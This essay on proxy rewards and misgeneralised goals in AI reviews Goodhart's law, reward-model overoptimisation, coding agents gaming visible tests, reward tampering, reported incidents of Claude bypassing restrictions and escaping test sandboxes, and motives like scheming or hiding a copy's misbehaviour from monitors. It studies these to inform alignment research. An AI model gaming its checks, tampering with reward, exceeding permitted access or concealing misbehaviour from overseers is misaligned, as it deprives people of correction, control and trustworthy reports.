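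A made-up case in two dimensions shows how optimising a proxy can first raise the intended reward and then lower it. Let non-negative numbers x and y describe a policy, with x + y at most 4. The intended reward is 3x + y and the proxy is x + 3y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are about 53 degrees apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It goes straight to (1, 3), where the proxy has risen from 0 to 10 and the intended reward from 0 to 6. Because x + y has now reached its limit of 4, training can raise the proxy further only by reducing x to increase y. It moves along the limit to (0, 4), where the proxy reaches its maximum of 12 and the intended reward has fallen to 4.

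Hitting a wall does not always lower the intended reward. If the limits were instead 2 for x and 3 for y, training would reach (1, 3) as before and then slide to (2, 3), and the intended reward would keep rising, from 6 to 9. Karwowski and colleagues explain that training typically hits one wall after another, changing direction each time, and that each new direction may lower the intended reward. The risk grows as training continues and is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

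To see how often optimising a proxy lowers the intended reward, they generated small grids, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random rewards, and optimised proxies that blended the two in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the intended reward fell at some point as optimisation pressure increased. This is enough to show that the effect doesn't require a contrived set-up, but random rewards are a poor guide to how often it occurs with rewards that people have designed.

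The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is at most θ. Write J₁ for a policy's expected proxy reward, η for its point in the space, and R₁ for the proxy's direction within the region. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

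The left side is how much proxy reward the next step gains per unit of distance. When this gain is small, the step points far from the proxy's direction, and at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall. In the made-up case, the threshold is about 2.5. The first leg gains about 3.2 per unit and the slide along the wall gains 1.4, so the rule stops training at (1, 3), where the intended reward is at its peak. With the other set of limits, the slide gains only 1 per unit, so the rule stops at (1, 3) again and needlessly gives up a third of the available 9 points.

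Karwowski and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also relies on θ being an upper bound on the real angle. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as having no rule.

That bound is especially hard to get when the goals are strictly confounded. Two such goals can give identical rewards for every state and action covered in training, and the angle between them then depends entirely on states and actions that training didn't cover. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. More data of the same kind would not help here, and expert judgements would help only if the experts looked at cases where the goals differ.

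### Twenty questions' worth of evidence from reward models

Researchers measure optimisation pressure on language models using KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of a model's answers has moved from where it started. For a system that takes the best of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly. It is about 3.6 when n is 100, 8.2 when n is 10,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. A divergence of 10 is equivalent to roughly 14 yes-or-no questions, and twenty such questions are enough to single out one item from about a million.

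Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track how a proxy fails. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels and optimised against these proxies, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

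The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for the best of n was

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks when d is α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on preferring length well past the point where it helps.

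Later work found the same pattern in other settings, with exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted a similar curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as optimisation pressure grows, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

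Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons before choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

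where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Designers should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. Once the data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain would take about the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The experiments fit this well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost equally well.

The theory assumes that an answer nobody compared is average in quality, so choosing one by mistake wastes effort but does no special harm. An answer that is bad because it scores so well would violate that assumption.

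Recent systems still show the effect. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a model chose among more answers. Subtracting points from unfamiliar answers stopped the decline. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on a score for each step of their reasoning reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot controllers picked actions with inflated scores more often as they chose among more candidates. Picking randomly from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly.

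None of these experiments isolates strict confounding, because the proxies also made ordinary mistakes on familiar answers. They do show that selection concentrates on a proxy's errors and that new information matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the last. New feedback provides information that more of the old data would not, because people are judging the answers that the search found.

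### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy is certain to end badly. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

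Their first theorem generalises this. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of value, however low, full optimisation of the proxy will end below that level if some missing attribute can fall far enough.

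Neth, a philosopher, accepts the first theorem and raises two objections to the second. One is that the second theorem shows only what would happen if attributes could fall far enough, and perhaps they cannot. Suppose value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising the proxy reduces y to 0 and gives a value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), where value is 6, but a small improvement if it starts at (2, 2), where value is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why optimisation does harm in only one.

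The other objection is that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. But a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's world. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states keep some missing attribute above its minimum. It implies that optimising the proxy will not reach the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present.

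The argument from Actual Balance is more persuasive because it depends on how good the world is now, not on how much worse it could get. But Neth notes that the result concerns the long run, without specifying how long that is, and that a proxy could do a lot of good first. He also notes that the result covers proxies that merely correlate with what people value. If value depends only on x and the proxy is y, full optimisation of y drives x to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

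That last case comes closest to two confounded goals, and it shows that the theorems assume giving up some x frees resources for more y. In CoinRun levels that end with the coin, an agent that runs right gains nothing by avoiding the coin, so no amount of optimisation on those levels would make it do so. The theorems apply only when an agent can do better on the proxy by sacrificing the intended goal, so they don't refute the claim that the two goals agree in every situation the agent can reach.

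A proxy can lead an agent away from the real goal even when the extra reward looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal earns 20 times as much, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying at the intermediate step earns more on average, so an agent that maximises the proxy never goes on to the real goal.

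### If the search stops early

Someone who thinks the difference doesn't matter can reply that real systems never optimise completely. A weak enough search may never reach an option where the goals differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and trouble comes from optimising too hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the reply by proving that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The table of n options shows the same pattern, with the best results at about 30 draws.

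Choosing the right number of draws is difficult because designers need to know how common bad options are and how bad the worst ones are. In the table, 100 draws keep the risk of a bad choice at about 1%. If bad options were ten times as common, designers would have to stop at ten draws for the same risk. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes catastrophic results from merely suboptimal ones by comparing them with two reference points: what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and what would happen if the world followed a course unrelated to human preferences. The second is typically far worse.

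Limiting how many options a system considers per decision also doesn't limit how many it considers in total. Over 100 decisions, a system that considers 100 options each time has a 63% chance of making at least one bad choice, the same as a system that considers 10,000 options in a single decision. If the first system learns from its successes, it may then repeat the bad choice every time.

Counting options works only if the search draws them at random. Planning and reinforcement learning build on whatever has scored well so far, so they may reach a rare option in far fewer attempts. KL divergence can't reliably replace counting. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for similar results, and they warn that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially.

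*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends quantilisation, which means choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best one. This makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a random draw, however well it scores. An option that a random draw would pick one time in 10,000 then has at most a 1% chance of being chosen in each decision. The guarantee depends on knowing how common the bad options are.

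Confounded data can only loosely limit how often an option separates the two goals. If 100,000 randomly drawn training options included none that did, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, a system that took the best of 10,000 options could make a bad choice 26% of the time. This figure also assumes that the system keeps drawing options from the same source as the training data, but new abilities could give it options that the source never contained.

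## What changes when the system becomes more capable

Suppose engineers give the delivery robot a faster planner, a better arm and an internet connection, but don't change its goal. It can now do new things, such as opening the sensor's casing or logging in to the computer that records deliveries. It also understands its surroundings better, so it may work out what else would satisfy its goal. And if it can reason about its own behaviour, it may question the goal and start pursuing a different one. Any of these changes can create a new separating case.

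Greater ability may also help, because a more capable system may understand better what its designers meant. The evidence so far points both ways.

### Faster traffic, longer journeys

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing from the true reward in a plausible way, for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies, varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment, and scored the results on both the proxy and the true reward.

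| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell as networks grew? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
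| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised average speed, the proxy, but it also raised average commute time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a proxy that worked.

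Other kinds of ability had similar effects. When the agent could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Most of the proxies looked like reasonable measures. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of an agent from very early in training and 30 runs of one taken when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually strong and positive, though lower for the trained agent. Pairs of rewards with very high correlations produced no reward hacking.

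The researchers chose flawed proxies on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail. It is also debatable whether the diabetes case was a failure. The larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward in that case was the cost to a patient with little money. In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting was harmless because agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

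### Language models that can read the instructions

The agents in those simulations had only the reward to guide them, whereas a language model can read a description of what its user wants. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. For a database, the visible tests checked features one at a time, such as joining tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests.

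Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam, used here as the measure of capability, but even the strongest models had one. Zhao and colleagues think stronger models are better at inferring the design that the tests and specification imply. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that greater capability brings a system closer to the intended goal.

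The gap also grew with the length of the task. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. People tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so users could see larger gaps than before even if a model improved at every length.

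These figures are weaker evidence about goals than they appear to be, because the gap includes failures by agents that were trying to do the task. An agent that tries to build a working database but gets the interactions wrong may score the same as one that tries only to pass the visible tests. More capable agents are also better programmers, which could by itself explain some of the improvement.

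*EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found less reward hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but those models were also newer, and Anthropic may have trained them more carefully against it. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found the opposite pattern in another model family, with exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of size from such comparisons, since training, prompts and tasks also differ. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), directly optimising the visible reward raised it without improving a hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered the safety score.

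A sound argument supports the hopeful view. A system can't pursue a goal it can't represent, and a large language model, unlike a maze agent, starts with a detailed representation of what users usually want. If training only has to connect that representation to the model's choices, greater capability removes an obstacle to learning the intended goal.

But a system can represent the intended goal without acting on it, like the Charter reader that recited its rules and then broke them. A more capable model is also better at predicting what a grader will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one training environment, visible reward hacking appeared only once probes showed that a model had learned to represent the grader's standards. Across three families of small models, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on this measure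 than the original versions. Their safety training could partly stop them from acting on those representations.

### Sweetness without sugar

People who expect the problem to get worse as AI systems become more capable often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. For our ancestors, sweetness indicated energy-rich food such as ripe fruit, and sex often led to children, so genes for enjoying both spread. Humans later became clever enough to get these pleasures without the energy or the children, by making reliable contraceptives and sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides almost no energy.

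Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of artificial sweeteners in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI system to behave well will likewise leave it with preferences that only happened to fit good behaviour during training, and that a superintelligent system would satisfy those preferences in ways its makers never wanted. Soares had made a related point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, so it was no surprise that they ate and mated for other reasons. Humans can reason about it, but they "invent condoms" instead of adopting it as their goal.

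Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution and AI training work too differently for this comparison. Evolution shaped a learning process and some built-in rewards, and each person then learned values from experience. Evolution could adjust that process only once per generation, while the brain learned constantly. When culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, human ability rose much too fast for evolution to respond. AI training directly adjusts the network that acts, so Pope sees no reason to expect it to fall behind in the same way.

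Pope also disputes that modern tastes are a case of misgeneralisation. A person who loves ice cream has usually eaten it since childhood, and so learned from different experiences than an ancestor on the savannah did. This differs from training one system in one place and then moving it to another. Nora Belrose and Pope added in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, whereas evolution could not do this to a brain.

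Others question whether evolution failed at all. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) points out that there are about eight billion humans, a great success by evolution's standard. That is true so far, although the average number of children per woman has more than halved since the 1960s.

Pope's objections seriously weaken the analogy as a forecast, because we can't infer how often AI training will produce a proxy goal from one species shaped by a very different process. But the analogy still supports the narrower claim that a new option can separate two goals within a single lifetime, even if evolution is a poor model of how those goals arose. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and many women who began taking it had formed their desires before it was available. The pill separated sex from pregnancy for them without requiring any change in what they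 wanted.

### Paper in front of the camera

The women who took the pill relied on others to develop it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might deliberately look for an option that separates two confounded goals, to find out which one its reward tracks.

In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, which have always been the same. To find out which is right, the agent could put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Its reward would then be the 1 on the paper, and it would have good reason to keep the paper there.

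Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many more steps the agent expects to take. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.7 per step and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera counts. A test with the paper takes one step, which earns nothing if the box counts. If the camera counts, the agent earns 1 on that step and can earn 1 on every later step. The test then raises the agent's expected total reward if more than about 231 steps remain. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards would need to think the chance was nearly a third. If the chance were one in a billion, the agent would need more than two billion steps.

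Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers want.
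4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions probably include some way to take control of its reward and keep it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as humans, when winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to the sheet of paper. The other two lead to catastrophe, because an agent that wants its reward to stay at 1 has reason to stop anyone from removing the paper. It would also keep finding uses for more resources, since extra defences (Cohen mentions protection against comets) always make the reward slightly safer. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigned probabilities to the assumptions and put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%.

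Designers could try marking some rewards as false, for example by covering the camera during training and then pressing a button to tell the agent that the reward it just saw doesn't count. Cohen replies that the agent could revise its second explanation to "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". That explanation is more complicated, so enough exceptions might make the agent favour the explanation based on the box, but nobody has shown that they would.

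Some agents clearly don't meet the assumptions. A chess program has a very simple explanation for its reward, which is that winning earns it. The alternative requires a planet, a computer and a way to interfere with that computer through chess moves, and the program would have no reason to take this seriously. Cohen also accepts that an agent with a short enough planning horizon would not run the test, and has designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

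A deeper objection is that a trained system may not care about reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming something the network wants. The CoinRun agent fits this description, since it kept running right, past the wall to which its critic gave the highest value. Cohen answers that some agents will have to learn new tasks as they go. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. It could then interfere with that observation.

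This answer works for an agent that learns its goal from a score while it is acting. It is less convincing for a system whose goal was already fixed by training, or that takes its goals from written requests. Language models have shown the behaviour in an artificial setting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. On a new task, some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of attempts. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the rewriting. According to the review, the main uncertainty is whether models would do this under natural conditions.

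### When cheating starts to pay

Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would tamper with its reward in a way people could notice, because they would shut it down and it would get less reward over the long term. Such an agent would behave well for as long as it expected people to shut it down for tampering.

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out that when a system becomes able to gain by acting against its developers' wishes, that change is a distribution shift, so the usual statistical guarantees from testing don't carry over. He considers this shift very hard to overcome.

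A smooth gain in ability can cause a sudden change in the delivery robot's behaviour, even when its goal stays the same. For a sensor-seeker, a delivery was worth 7 and a false reading 9. Suppose engineers now check the deliveries and cancel any false reading they find, which leaves the robot with −1. If p is the chance of going unnoticed, a false reading is worth 10p − 1 on average, so the robot prefers it only when p is above 80%. As the robot's skill raises p from 10% to 79%, it delivers every parcel, but at 81% it starts producing false readings instead.

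Developers can stage such an opportunity as a test, but a more capable system may be better at recognizing the test.

### Second thoughts about the goal

A more capable system may also change its goal. AI agents already divide a request into smaller tasks and check whether each task serves the request. An agent could go on to ask what the request itself is for. It might conclude that its real aim is to please the user, to follow the rules or to do good, and those aims sometimes call for different actions. If the agent has long-term memory, it could carry that conclusion into later work. An agent can also apply its goal to situations far outside its training data just by reasoning, even if the world has not changed. For example, it might ask what its goal would imply if it ran a whole company, a case it may never have met in training.

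Goals may be more stable than this suggests. People can think about why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and training may instil the habit of following instructions just as firmly. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a goal will usually try to keep it, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. That would protect a proxy goal as well as an intended one. But hunger strikers show that a goal reached by reasoning can override a very strong drive.

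There is little direct evidence on this. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), James Lucassen and colleagues tested language models for two warning signs: a tendency to step back from a task and reconsider priorities, and unstable preferences. Both increased with model size and capability. The experiments did not show a model revising its most basic goals. Reflection could also help, because a system that had learned to please its graders might realise that its designers wanted something else and decide to provide that.

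### Forms on real websites

Recent incidents show how easily capable agents reach situations nobody planned for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real systems in ways the company had not intended. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

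IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. This did not take exceptional ability, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and needed only internet access and enough skill to fill in a form.

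None of this proves that Claude has a proxy goal. A model that wants to complete its task exactly as the user intended might still work around an obstacle because it misjudges what the user would allow, or mistake a real website for part of a test. A model whose goal is to finish the task by any available means could do the same things. In September, Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents from cybersecurity exercises and found that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises, though in some cases they had tried to stop the task. That counts against their secretly pursuing something unrelated, but it doesn't establish whether they wanted to do the exercise properly or to get the answer.

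The incidents bear more directly on premise 1, which covers every situation that arises in deployment. Developers often can't list those situations, even for their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent evaluations found mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes meant to contain models during testing. Models had taken advantage of these mistakes, although none had compromised an outside system. The company has since added an automatic check that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and according to IANS it has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. These measures limit what the models can reach even if nobody knows which goals they have.

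## Whether the two goals produce the same behaviour while the correlation holds

Suppose the delivery robot's surroundings never change, it never finds a way to trigger the sensor without a parcel, and every sensor reading in its working life comes with a real delivery. Premise 1 then seems to be true. Under Premise 2, a robot that values sensor readings would then behave like one that values parcels. This could still be false, because a system that plans ahead can prepare for events it thinks might happen, even if they never do.

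### The spare key

Suppose the engineers who check the robot's deliveries now catch and cancel every false reading. The sensor's wiring is covered by a locked casing, and the robot finds a spare key to the casing. Keeping the key slows the robot slightly, for a loss of 1. While the checks continue, the key is useless under either goal. If the checks stopped, a sensor-seeker could open the casing and produce false readings worth 50 in total, but a parcel-seeker would still have no use for the key.

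Let p be the robot's estimate of the chance that the checks will stop. Keeping the key is then worth 50p − 1 to a sensor-seeker, which is positive only when p is above 2%.

| Estimated chance that the checks stop | Value of keeping the key to a sensor-seeker | Value to a parcel-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 1% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2% | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | 1.5 | −1 |
| 20% | 9 | −1 |

A sensor-seeker that estimates a 5% chance that the engineers will stop checking keeps the key. If they never stop, it never produces a false reading, but it has behaved differently from a parcel-seeker since the day it found the key. It hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since events with a 5% chance usually don't occur.

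The threshold is what the robot gives up for the option divided by what the option would be worth. If the false readings were worth 5,000, a sensor-seeker would keep the key at any chance above 0.02%. A recurring loss is harder to justify. If the robot loses 1 every day it keeps the key, and the checks have the same chance p of ending on each day, it expects to lose 1/p in total before they end. This is worthwhile only if 1/p is below 50. The threshold is again 2%, but per day, so the robot would have to expect the checks to end within about seven weeks.

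A defender of the argument could say that premise 1 is false here, not premise 2, because the two goals rank the options for the key differently. That depends on what it means for a goal to rank options. If options are ranked by what actually happens, both goals rank leaving the key above keeping it, since nobody ever uses it, so premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. If they are ranked by what the robot expects to happen, the two goals rank them differently, so premise 1 is false. On either reading, the argument depends on what the system believes.

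### Systems with no reason to prepare

If a sensor-seeker correctly believes that the checks will never stop, it sets p at zero and leaves the key where it is. Premise 2 holds for such a system, other things being equal. Similarly, a program that plans its tic-tac-toe moves correctly treats the rules as fixed during a game, so it has no reason to prepare for different ones.

But the designers would need to know both that the goals cannot separate and that the system believes this. Even if they prove the first to their own satisfaction, the system may not believe it. And a planner that is nearly certain the goals cannot separate may still consider the option if it is valuable enough.

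Many systems may have no beliefs about whether the two goals could separate. Nothing in the CoinRun experiments suggests that the agent represented the possibility of a coin somewhere else. It may just have had habits, such as running right and jumping when an enemy came near. Such a system has no plan for when the goals separate, so premise 2 is plausible for it while they stay together. Even a system that makes odd preparations may not be planning, since the agent in the Keys and Chests game probably collected its useless keys out of habit.

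### Motives that earn the same reward

A language model trained to write code could be a planner, a collection of habits or a mixture of the two. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a way to work out which motives can survive such training. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions, so the trained AI is likely to have patterns whose effects caused training to strengthen them.

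In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some result. Two AIs with the same motivation can therefore act differently if they expect different things to happen. Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations only to predict decisions, and don't assume that any part of the network resembles a motivation or a belief.

In the simplified coding example, the AI's actions determine how many tests the code passes and how highly a reward model scores it. The reward is the sum of these two numbers, and it determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have in deployment. That influence then has further effects on the world. An AI could care about something at any point in this chain and still get the highest possible reward.

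*Fitness-seekers* care about being selected, or about something that closely causes it, such as the reward. *Schemers* care about a later effect of being selected. Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of an AI that wants many paperclips to exist in the distant future. It therefore wants power, so it does whatever training rewards in order to be deployed. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that together earn a high reward, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the reward model in another. Some of these motives may be little more than habits.

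If only one way of behaving earns the maximum reward, ideal versions of the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge behave identically in training, but they may behave very differently later. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a fitness-seeker to keep doing roughly what training would reward, perhaps in case it is still in training. They expect a schemer to try to gain long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge could do nearly anything, including carry on much as before, depending on its ingredients.

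Some of these differences could appear without any change in the AI's ordinary work. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares an AI that wants reward now with one that wants to keep its influence. In an experiment known as an honest test, developers truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. The reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. The influence-seeker, like the robot with the key, gives up the immediate gain. It refuses the offer because it could lose its place in deployment by accepting.

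An honest test works only if the AI believes the offer. Redwood Research points out that the AI may suspect that the developers plan to interrupt the test and train against its choice. If they do train against bad results, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust the next offer. Its refusal would then look the same as a refusal by an influence-seeker or by an AI with the goal its designers intended.

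The two goals could also produce different behaviour on a routine job. Suppose developers use one copy of an AI to check another copy's work for misbehaviour. A reward-seeker has reason to report any misbehaviour the developers could verify, because the report might earn a reward. An influence-seeker might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

Other pairs of motives really do come to the same thing. In reinforcement learning, the return for an action at step t is

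$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. One AI might care about the total reward for a whole task and another only about the return for its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is usual for language models, both want that final reward to be as high as possible. They should then behave alike for as long as rewards keep arriving in this way and neither expects that to change.

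The behavioural selection model does not determine which motive a given AI will have. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which makes schemers more likely if training picks among motives somewhat at random. But scheming requires extra reasoning about why reward is useful, and a schemer that only ever needs to get reward may gradually turn into a reward-seeker. Habits are quicker than either, but they fail in unfamiliar training tasks, where a general motive such as reward-seeking would still work. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models often finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, so training need not produce the fittest motive. The behavioural selection model also largely leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own goals.

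These arguments are about what could happen, and observing ordinary behaviour would not settle them. An experimenter needs to make the motives lead to different actions, and can do so by changing what the AI believes.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker does what the developers want as long as the grader rewards it.

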